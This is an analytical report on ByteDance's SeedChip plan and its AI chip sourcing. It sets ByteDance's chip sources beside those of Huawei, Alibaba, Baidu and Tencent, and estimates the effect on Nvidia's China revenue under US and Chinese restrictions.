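Four racks hold 288 chips and five hold 360, so Aolani could provide ByteDance with only four of the planned 500 racks without crossing the threshold. Using an intermediary would not help, because the rule also covers computing power that a Chinese company obtains indirectly, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). If Aolani was already above the threshold when the rule took effect, it has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

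Malaysia could also restrict the arrangement. In November, it said it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips, 박 reported. It has a reason to act because the US has threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

ByteDance appears to have a lot of other capacity at stake in the region. DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company expanding in the Malaysian state of Johor, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer. Reuters presumed this was ByteDance, according to 황 (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. DayOne raised about $3.67 billion in further financing for Johor in October. Companies like DayOne often rent out buildings, power and cooling, so the revenue figure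 doesn't show how many chips ByteDance uses there or who owns them.

### How Nvidia earns money from chips ByteDance rents

Under the Malaysian plan, Aivres would build Nvidia's B200 chips into servers and sell the servers to Aolani, and ByteDance would pay Aolani to use them. Nvidia gets paid when it sells the chips, so ByteDance's demand would produce revenue for Nvidia without any chips entering China. The sales would not count as licensed Hopper shipments to China, because the B200 is not a Hopper chip and the servers would be in Malaysia.

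Nvidia may already have included ByteDance's spending in Malaysia in its forecast for the rest of the world, because an order from Aolani is a sale to a South-East Asian company. Investors can easily miss this. Phillips, in *CNBC: ByteDance building AI chip capacity outside China*, concluded in March that the spending would be additional to Nvidia's forecast because the forecast left out Chinese data-centre revenue.

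This also makes it harder to measure what SeedChip could cost Nvidia. If ByteDance moved work from rented Blackwell chips to its own, Nvidia's reported sales to China would stay the same. The loss would appear in orders from companies such as Aolani, though perhaps not straight away, since Nvidia would already have been paid for the racks and Aolani could rent them to somebody else.

### Orders from Chinese chipmakers

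ByteDance's best-documented order from a Chinese supplier in 2026 was with Iluvatar CoreX, a GPU designer in Shanghai. On 18 June, Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post, citing two people, that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar's AI processors at a favourable price. A week later, Charlene Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar. These may well be the same order, although Liu described a completed purchase and Chen a planned one.

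Iluvatar's chips would do the same kind of work as SeedChip, and 50,000 of them is half of ByteDance's production target for its own chip. If ByteDance later replaced Iluvatar's chips with SeedChips, Nvidia would not lose any sales.

Analysts put Iluvatar in a second tier of Chinese chipmakers, behind Huawei and Cambricon. Liu reported that ByteDance was talking to a few other domestic companies about orders. Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame are in the same tier and had been trying to win orders from large Chinese cloud companies.

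Less is known about ByteDance's orders from the two leaders, Huawei and Cambricon. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story published on 2 December, describes both as long-standing suppliers of ByteDance. It cites two people who said ByteDance would keep buying from both in 2027, but gives no quantities or prices.

Using this many suppliers is expensive. eWeek notes that code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, has to be reworked for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Cambricon's and Iluvatar's chips need their own versions, and SeedChip would need another. ByteDance would probably avoid most of this work if it could buy all the chips it wanted from one good supplier, so its range of suppliers suggests a shortage. But competition among suppliers also gives ByteDance bargaining power, which may help explain Iluvatar's favourable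 price.

### Training Seed-OSS on Chinese chips

ByteDance has also used Chinese chips for training. In December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training ByteDance's large models, said the company had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models entirely on Chinese chips. During pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines its behaviour. ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, released the models in 2025 for anyone to download.

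Zhu was speaking at a ceremony for ByteDance's research scholarships. 王 (2026) printed the text in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, and 东方财富网's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026) quotes the same remarks. Zhu did not name the chips or say how many ByteDance used, how long the training took or what it cost.

The disclosure shows that Chinese chips could complete a serious training run and that ByteDance's engineers could adapt their software to do it. Such a run is demanding because a fault in one chip can interrupt all the others. The disclosure does not show that the chips were competitive with Nvidia's, since ByteDance could have completed the run with slow chips and many interruptions.

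Seed-OSS was also small by the standards of ByteDance's later plans. It has 36 billion parameters, and ByteDance trained it on 12 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

If 10,000 H200s ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they could finish in about eight days.

In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) reported on plans for a far larger model. Models of that size usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If this one used 200 billion per token and trained on 100 trillion tokens, its training would take about 46 times as much arithmetic as Seed-OSS's. The same 10,000 H200s would need nearly a year, while the planned Malaysian cluster would need about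 six weeks. The parameter and token figures are both invented, but Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading American developers pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens.

We can therefore infer little from Seed-OSS about how ByteDance trains its largest models. The company reportedly trained Doubao on Nvidia chips abroad, and Zhu did not say otherwise. Zhu said only that Chinese chips "may" provide important support for large-scale training in future, and that the experience with Seed-OSS would help ByteDance run larger jobs on the next generation of those chips.

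Analysts at the brokerage CITIC Securities were somewhat more optimistic. They still saw a gap between Huawei's newest chip and advanced foreign hardware, but expected Chinese chips to handle training and inference for more large models in 2027, according to 吕 (2026), in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*.

### Moving the 2027 budget

By December, ByteDance was redirecting part of its 2027 budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to AsiaOne. Two people said the company would spend more on its own AI chips. ByteDance had not decided how much to move because it was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the November rule.

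This is the most direct evidence that ByteDance's own chips could take money from Nvidia. But the company was more likely moving money because of the US rule, which threatened the computing power it rented abroad, than because its own chip had proved better than Nvidia's. Three weeks earlier, LatePost had reported that a ByteDance accelerator had fallen short of expectations.

The money may also be hard to spend. People familiar with the companies' plans said that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has faced limits on its expansion. A ByteDance-designed chip made abroad would avoid those limits but be subject to the US foundry rules. AsiaOne reported that TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule and was generally steering those designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Those processes are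 too old for an efficient data-centre accelerator.

ByteDance could therefore cut its Nvidia budget and still not get enough chips to replace what it gave up. It would then have to train smaller models or release them more slowly. In December, Zhu said ByteDance was considerably behind the leading American AI companies, which had invested more heavily, and needed to concentrate its already limited resources on one larger model.

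### Replacement, or whatever ByteDance can get?

Until November 2026, ByteDance mostly seemed to be buying whatever chips it could get. It planned to increase its Nvidia budget by 18%, sought tens of thousands of Blackwell chips in Malaysia, and accepted H200s when Chinese officials were encouraging domestic alternatives. These decisions suggest that it wasn't trying to give up Nvidia. eWeek reached a similar conclusion in June, calling ByteDance's move to Chinese chips "policy-driven adaptation, not proof that Chinese chips have caught up".

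Seed-OSS is some evidence for replacement, because ByteDance was learning to train on Chinese chips more than a year before the November rule. But by 2025 the company already had reason to fear losing its Nvidia supply, so the project could equally have been preparation for a cutoff.

Nvidia loses a year's revenue from any spending that ByteDance moves to Huawei, Cambricon or its own chips, even if ByteDance would have preferred to buy from Nvidia. Some of the work may also stay on those chips in later years, most likely inference, for which ByteDance has already bought Chinese chips in large numbers.

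If the US government licenses the data centres that ByteDance rents from, and ByteDance still spends the money on Chinese suppliers' chips and its own, the company will have begun to replace Nvidia.

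## What other Chinese technology companies use instead of Nvidia chips

Nvidia was losing sales to Chinese chips before SeedChip could have had any effect. The market research firm IDC estimates that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI accelerators in China in 2025, Alibaba 265,000 and Baidu 116,000 (*Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, a Reuters story in Khaleej Times, 2026). Going by Reuters' reporting, ByteDance did not yet have a sample of its own chip in February 2026.

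Chinese companies have reduced their reliance on US chipmakers by designing chips for their own data centres, selling chips to other companies, or buying from a Chinese supplier. A company that designs its own chip avoids paying a supplier's profit margin but has to cover the large design cost itself. Selling the chip as well spreads that cost over more units, but rivals may be reluctant to buy it. ByteDance, for example, competes with Alibaba in cloud computing and chatbots, so it has good reason not to depend on Alibaba's chips. Buying chips from a supplier such as Huawei is much quicker than designing one, but the buyer has to compete for scarce chips and adapt its software to them.

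| Company | Main approach | Own accelerators shipped in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Sells chips and complete AI systems | 812,000 | Ascend 950 in production |
| Alibaba | Designs chips for its cloud, which also serves outside customers | 265,000 | Second Zhenwu chip launched, third due in early 2027 |
| Baidu | Designs chips for itself and sells them | 116,000 | Shipped about 80,000 in the first half of the year |
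| Tencent | Buys from other companies | None reported | Moving part of its Nvidia budget to domestic chips |
| ByteDance | Buys from other companies while developing its own chip | None reported | One chip reportedly fell short, successor in development |

### Alibaba's head start

The Zhenwu 810E, from Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, handles both training and inference and has 96 GB of memory. T-Head unveiled it in January 2026 but had probably been making it since 2024. Wccftech published a T-Head roadmap that dates the chip to the second quarter of 2024, and the shipment figures fit that date. T-Head had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips by April 2026, but IDC's estimates for 2025 and early 2026 account for only about 360,000, so T-Head probably shipped around 200,000 before 2025.

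In May, T-Head launched the Zhenwu M890, with 144 GB of memory and three times the performance of the 810E, according to Chen Yangyuan's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*. The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens* describes the chip as a competitor to Nvidia's H100 generation. Peddie's *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, however, gives it a rating of 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 61% of the rating of the H100 and H200. The 560,000 shipments that Peddie attributes to the M890 are the total for the whole Zhenwu series.

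Alibaba announced a third chip, the Zhenwu V900, in September. In a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), it promises three times the M890's performance, 216 GB of memory and mass production in the first quarter of 2027. T-Head's May roadmap had scheduled the V900's release for the third quarter of 2027, so the company has brought it forward. The V900 would be nearly twice as fast as an H200 if Alibaba means three times the M890's 16-bit speed, but it did not say which precision it compared, and a chip can gain much more speed at lower precision.

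T-Head's customers include the state-owned operator China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. The company had more than 400 customers in the spring and, by Alibaba's count, more than 650 in September. Over 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba's cloud serve outside clients, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong*. Many of these clients presumably rent computing time rather than buy chips, so they may not have chosen Alibaba's processor over Nvidia's.

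T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September. The exchange has cleared Alibaba to spin it off, but T-Head still needs approval for the listing, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). Alibaba expects to keep control. A listing would let T-Head raise money for chip development separately from Alibaba, but it would not give T-Head more manufacturing capacity. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said global shortages were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand its computing power. *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it was unclear whether the Chinese foundry SMIC makes Alibaba's chips.

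In February 2026, Alibaba was at least two years ahead of ByteDance. It had released its first Zhenwu chip, the 810E, around the second quarter of 2024, while ByteDance was hoping for samples of its own chip by the end of March 2026. The gap has since grown. If ByteDance has to wait for the successor to its disappointing chip, it is unlikely to have a large first batch before 2028, about four years after Alibaba released the 810E.

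### Baidu and Tencent

Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, shipped slightly more accelerators in 2025 than ByteDance hoped to make in 2026. Baidu also had far more experience. In December 2019, Baidu and Samsung announced that the first Kunlun chip was ready for production and that Samsung would make it. Samsung put the processor and HBM in one package, much as it might have done for SeedChip. At the time, the US had not yet restricted either part of this arrangement.

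Baidu was therefore about six years ahead of ByteDance in February 2026, measured by when each had its first AI chip ready for volume production. It is still well ahead. Kunlunxin shipped roughly 80,000 chips in the first half of 2026. It also has customers outside Baidu, and in 2025 it won orders worth more than 1 billion yuan from suppliers to China Mobile, the country's largest mobile operator. Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026, eight months before T-Head.

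Tencent depends much more on other companies' chips. It unveiled an inference chip called Zixiao in 2021, but the published IDC figures do not list Tencent among the makers. It is also a customer and major shareholder of Enflame, one of the smaller Chinese chip designers. Tencent received about as many H200s as ByteDance in the summer of 2026. In December, Reuters reported that Tencent was moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to domestic chips.

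Tencent had shown an interest in custom chips several years before ByteDance's plan became public, but there is no evidence that it was ahead in volume. Its purchases from other chipmakers are a greater concern for Nvidia than its own designs, because a large internet company can cut its Nvidia orders by buying from Huawei or Enflame even if its own chip never reaches volume production.

### Huawei's Ascend 950

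The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia in 2026 is Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a US research group that studies trends in AI, has compared it with Nvidia's chips and estimated how many Huawei can make. The chip comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The total processing performance (TPP) figures below are calculated from the published ratings.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Zhenwu M890 | Nvidia H200 |
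|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 8,000 | 8,000 | 9,600 | 15,832 |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Not published | 4.8 TB/s |

Huawei designed the two versions for different stages of inference. The 950PR is for prefill, when a model processes a user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It probably uses a cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. The 950DT is for decode, when the model generates its answer one token at a time, so memory bandwidth matters more. It uses HBM, which is scarce.

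For a single user, reading the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter model considered earlier takes 17.5 milliseconds on the 950DT, the same as on an H20, and about 44 on the 950PR. Huawei can sell large numbers of 950PRs without HBM, but they generate answers slowly when used alone.

McGuire points out that the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than Huawei's previous chip, the Ascend 910C. Epoch AI attributes this to manufacturing. The 910C had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each from SMIC. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so Huawei gave up some speed to get more working chips.

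Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. That helps with work that engineers can divide into many small pieces. But a message between distant chips passes through several shared links, so performance depends heavily on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

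### DeepSeek, MiniMax and 98.5% of peak speed

DeepSeek has had more success running models (inference) on Huawei's chips than training them. It could not complete a training run for its R2 model on the chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. On 26 November 2026, DeepSeek updated FlashMLA, its software for attention, the calculation that relates each token in a text to the others. During prefill, when a model processes the prompt, the new code ran attention at up to 425 trillion operations per second on Huawei's Ascend 950, or about 98.5% of the hardware's peak, as 吕 reported.

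That is excellent engineering, but it does not make the Ascend 950 as fast as an Nvidia chip. Utilisation is the speed a program achieves divided by the chip's own maximum. A slow chip at 98.5% of its maximum can still lose to a fast one at half of its own. DeepSeek's result implies a peak of about 431 trillion operations per second, which suggests 16-bit arithmetic. The H200's 16-bit peak is about 989 trillion:

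425 ÷ 989 ≈ 43%

An H200 would match DeepSeek's result at only 43% utilisation.

The result also covers only one part of running a model. Suppose attention takes 30% of the time in prefill, and better code raises the chip's utilisation during attention from 70% to 98.5%. Attention then takes 29% less time, but prefill takes only about 9% less, because the chip still has to do the remaining calculations and exchange data with other chips.

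DeepSeek has also released production code for running models on Ascend chips. Analysts at CITIC Securities cited utilisation above 98% in key parts of prefill and decode when the 950DT ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They concluded that Chinese hardware was moving from usable to good, but wrote that its performance still trailed advanced foreign chips.

MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, adapted its M4 model to run on both the Ascend 950DT and systems built around Alibaba's M890. It cut the memory used for each token in a conversation to a quarter of what the previous version needed, then moved most of that data to solid-state drives. MiniMax says prefill became about 4.5 times faster and decode eight times faster. The memory changes ease the shortage of HBM, but MiniMax could use similar techniques on Nvidia's chips, so the gains do not show that Huawei's hardware has caught up.

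Both developers now have working software for the Ascend 950. They therefore have less reason to move their inference back to Nvidia when more of its chips become available, even if those chips stay faster.

### How much of the market Nvidia has lost

IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese makers. Nvidia's share fell from 55% for that year to 34% in the first half of 2026, when it shipped 678,000 cards, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Reuters reviewed the IDC reports and made both sets of figures public. Only percentages are available for the smaller companies in 2026, so the approximate counts below assume a total of 2 million cards.

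| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| Alibaba's T-Head | 265,000 (7%) | About 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | About 100,000 (5%) |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 116,000 (3%) | About 80,000 (4%) |
| Hygon | About 80,000 (2%) | About 60,000 (3%) |

Nvidia's share fell by 21 percentage points. Huawei gained about eight points, while T-Head and Kunlunxin together gained only one or two. Internet companies' own chip units therefore accounted for only a small part of Nvidia's loss in early 2026. Most of the gain went to companies that mainly sell chips to others, with Huawei far ahead.

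IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Few of the chips can have been licensed H200s, since Nvidia had shipped only small quantities of them by July. The rest could have been older chips, weaker models or chips that reached China through unofficial channels.

The mix matters because IDC counts cards, not computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that an average Huawei chip made in 2026 has about 59% of the H100's processing performance, so Huawei's 572,000 cards would equal about 336,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 cards would equal about 101,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or 678,000 if they were all H200s. Depending on the mix, Huawei supplied from half to more than three times as much processing performance as Nvidia.

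Other estimates use different definitions. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%. That implies only about 900,000 in 2025, compared with IDC's 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES must be leaving out many less powerful cards. Li's July headline, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026), is compatible with IDC's figures, since the five Chinese companies in the table had 47% between them and IDC tracks six more.

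In October 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from about 95% to zero, according to Counterpoint Research's *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025). He was probably describing new legal sales of advanced chips at the time, whereas IDC's 55% figure covers a full year, including the months before the US halted H20 exports.

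### Why Chinese companies cannot make enough chips

Chinese chip designers are mainly short of advanced manufacturing and HBM. US rules largely prevent them from using foreign foundries for powerful AI chips, so they compete for SMIC's limited capacity. SMIC also lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

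The Chinese government allocates much of this capacity. Sinolytics, a consultancy that studies China, reported that officials give priority to Huawei, then to companies such as Cambricon and Moore Threads. ByteDance would be a newcomer in that queue if it moved its own chip to a Chinese foundry.

HBM was the tighter limit in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips during the year, with memory from several sources:

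- **Ordinary memory:** 750,000 chips, all of them the 950PR.
- **Stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign HBM:** 430,000 of the older 910C.
- **Chinese-made HBM:** 240,000 of the 950DT.
- **HBM smuggled in 2026:** 80,000 of the 950DT.

A third of the total therefore depends on foreign HBM. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend mostly on Chinese memory makers and whatever it can smuggle.

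Those 1.5 million chips have the processing performance of about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million much faster chips in 2026, equal to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. In late 2025, McGuire estimated roughly 3% to 4%, assuming that Huawei would make one million to two million chips in 2026.

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumed that Huawei would get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers claimed more. The gap with Nvidia is the product of two ratios:

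| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

In this forecast, Chinese factories close much of the memory gap by 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's, so more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei less than it seems. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

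Measured by memory bandwidth instead, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028, not 1%. Huawei could also use more ordinary memory, as it did with the 950PR. Its output would still be far below Nvidia's in either case, and Epoch AI's estimate excludes Nvidia's advantage in software.

But Chinese companies can legally get only a very small part of Nvidia's worldwide output for use in mainland China. The roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100s in processing performance, or two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. If Beijing admitted them all at once, they would greatly ease the shortage and give Huawei's customers an alternative. As long as Beijing keeps them out, Huawei has customers for nearly everything it can make.

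### Good enough for inference

Although Chinese chips can be in short supply, Counterpoint argued in December 2025 that they were already "good enough" for high-volume inference, while Nvidia remained well ahead in training. It expected companies to use Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference, which is close to the policy Beijing adopted in 2026.

The evidence since then mostly supports this. DeepSeek and MiniMax have adapted recent models to the Ascend 950, and ByteDance reportedly ordered at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar. Judging by IDC's figures, Iluvatar shipped only about 50,000 cards in all of 2025, so this one order could match a year of its output. That suggests ByteDance found the chips useful, but also that a small supplier would have trouble meeting demand from several companies that large.

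Price comparisons also depend on the workload. Huawei's 950DT has no authoritative price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000. An H200 cost around $34,000 in China in late 2025, including a share of the server. On those figures, the 950DT costs about 16% more per unit of processing performance than the H200 but about 30% less per unit of memory bandwidth. It could be a bargain for decode and poor value for training, though the comparison favors Huawei because the 950DT's price excludes the server.

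Actual performance may also be lower than the ratings. Counterpoint puts the Ascend 910C's processing performance at 76% of the H200's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as the H100, which has the same processor as the H200. Better software can close some of the gap, as DeepSeek has done for attention on the newer chip.

Running a service such as Doubao on slower chips mainly means buying more chips, space and electricity, and the service can still work well if the company can get enough of them. Slower chips are a bigger problem for training, where thousands of chips have to work together.

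### Why companies moved away from Nvidia

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's falling share of China's AI chip market to US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of domestic chips and the need for Chinese import approval. Companies may also have wanted cheaper chips or a supply that neither government could cut off. These causes overlap, but different evidence would support each one.

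US restrictions prevent Chinese companies from installing Nvidia's newest chips in mainland China, and they stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Washington approved H200 sales in May 2026, but sales failed to recover because Beijing's import limits became the main obstacle.

Besides controlling imports, Beijing influences what companies buy. Local governments built computing centres in 2025 with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times. In November 2026, China Mobile began buying 52,160 accelerators for large AI systems, about two and a half times its first batch, 吕 reported. China Mobile is state-owned, so the order is strong evidence of government support for domestic chips but weak evidence that they are the best value. Sinolytics thinks the market is moving from "forced replacement" towards "demand-driven deployment" as inference grows. However, real demand for inference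 does not mean that buyers can freely choose their chips.

Cost was probably not the main cause of the shift. At its late-2025 price, an H200 provided slightly more processing performance per dollar than Huawei's 950DT would at the price Epoch AI assumed. A year later, the H200's unofficial price was much higher, which made the 950DT far cheaper for the same performance. But the restrictions had driven up the H200's price, so they caused much of Huawei's price advantage.

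Chinese companies' concern about supply is hard to separate from an ordinary wish for cheaper, better-suited chips. Alibaba founded its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018, and Baidu had its first Kunlun chip ready by the end of 2019, well before the US restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Google also designed its own chips without facing such restrictions. Alibaba and Baidu might have developed AI chips even without the restrictions, though these gave them a reason to make many more. ByteDance's decision to train Seed-OSS on Chinese chips is better evidence of concern about supply, because those chips were weakest at training.

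Chinese companies' choices abroad show their preferences more clearly, because Beijing's import limits do not apply there. ByteDance sought 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia rather than Ascend chips. Epoch AI also notes that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. This suggests that restrictions caused most of the shift away from Nvidia up to 2026. If Beijing admitted the H200s in Hong Kong and let companies use them for any work, the chips those companies chose for inference would show how much of that business Huawei could keep without Beijing's protection.

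## How much Nvidia revenue the plan could replace

If SeedChip performed like Nvidia's H20, 100,000 SeedChips could do the work of 15,000 to 83,000 H200s, depending on the kind of inference. At late-2025 Chinese prices, those H200s would have cost roughly $0.5 billion to $2.8 billion, less than 1% of the revenue Nvidia expects for its current financial year. Nvidia would probably lose less than that, because it could sell ByteDance only as many H200s as the US and Chinese governments allowed.

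### Nvidia's sales to China before and after the H20 restriction

Nvidia's annual report combines Chinese revenue from all products, including gaming cards and networking equipment. Its *Segment Information* puts revenue from customers headquartered in mainland China and Hong Kong at $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025, the last before the US restricted the H20. That was 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and about double the previous year's $12.3 billion. In the year to January 2026, Chinese revenue fell to $19.7 billion, or 9% of a much larger total.

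H20 sales account for about $4.7 billion of that $19.7 billion. The other $15 billion came from different products. Some of it may have come from equipment that Chinese companies bought for use or resale abroad, since Nvidia counts revenue by where the customer is headquartered. SeedChip could not have replaced most of that $15 billion.

The H20 figures are a better guide to what Nvidia could earn from Chinese data centres. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter ending 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, even though the US began requiring licences on 9 April. The requirement prevented it from shipping another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and about $8 billion in the next, according to VectorShift, which publishes summaries of earnings calls. Without the restriction, Nvidia would have sold $7 billion to $8 billion of H20s a quarter, or about $30 billion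 a year.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. This cost is separate from the $10.5 billion of sales it lost over the two quarters.

US licences did not bring the sales back. In August 2025, after Washington had begun to issue them, Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, VectorShift reported. It sold about $50 million and attributed the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift. Nvidia's total H20 revenue under those licences was about $60 million, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* section of its annual report.

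The H200 did better, but not until the second half of 2026:

| Quarter ended | Nvidia's total revenue | H20 or H200 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion | None |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $50 million |
| January 2026 | $68.1 billion | About $10 million |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | None |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | Under $0.9 billion |
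| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130.0 billion | None assumed |

The January 2026 figure is the $60 million minus the previous quarter's sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China for July 2025, though it sold some H20 stock elsewhere. The July 2026 figure comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Colette Kress, then finance chief, said H200 shipments to China-based customers were less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue.

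AsiaOne reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips for the quarter to 25 October, which was about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue. In April 2025, the H20 brought in nearly twice as much money and five times as large a share of revenue. At $34,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 71,000 H200s, so Nvidia was selling tens of thousands of them just before it stopped shipping.

Those H200 sales were also less profitable than most of Nvidia's business, so losing them would reduce its profit by less than losing the same revenue elsewhere. Kress said in August that Hopper shipments were lowering the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), which was about 75%. The 25% tariff is one likely reason.

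### What Nvidia expected from China

Later in February, after Reuters reported on SeedChip, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the quarter to April and assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. The US had just licensed small amounts of the H200 for particular Chinese customers, but Kress said Nvidia did not know whether China would allow any in, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*. She also warned that Chinese competitors were "making progress" and could disrupt the structure of the global AI industry in the long term.

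SeedChip could therefore threaten sales that Nvidia hoped to regain, but not sales in its forecast. This may be another reason Nvidia's share price barely moved after the story.

Nvidia left China out of its forecasts again in May, August and November. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 20 May, Kress said the company had still not earned anything from the H200 licences. The forecasts were cautious and did not predict zero sales in China. In August, Nvidia forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to October, excluding China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and licensed Hopper sales of $2.4 billion made up almost a third of the difference.

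In May 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, a month after he had called conceding it "a disservice to our country". His remark fairly described new data-centre sales at the time, since Nvidia had sold almost no licensed chips in China for a year. But it was too pessimistic about the market as a whole, because Nvidia still shipped more AI accelerators in China than Huawei did in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count. Huang was comparing Nvidia with Huawei and did not address internet companies' own chips.

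Nvidia's potential sales in China were much larger than its recent sales there. In November 2025, Huang estimated the market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. That figure is an upper limit on what Nvidia could have earned there, because Nvidia would have shared the market with Chinese chipmakers. It also comes from a company that wanted the restrictions lifted.

### How many H200s could SeedChip replace?

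The number depends on three things:

H200s replaced = SeedChips made × performance relative to an H200 × share of the work that Nvidia chips would otherwise have done

ByteDance reportedly plans to produce 100,000 SeedChips in 2026, possibly rising to 350,000 later. It has not published the chip's specifications, so the estimates here assume that SeedChip performs like Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of the H200's processing performance and 83% of its memory bandwidth.

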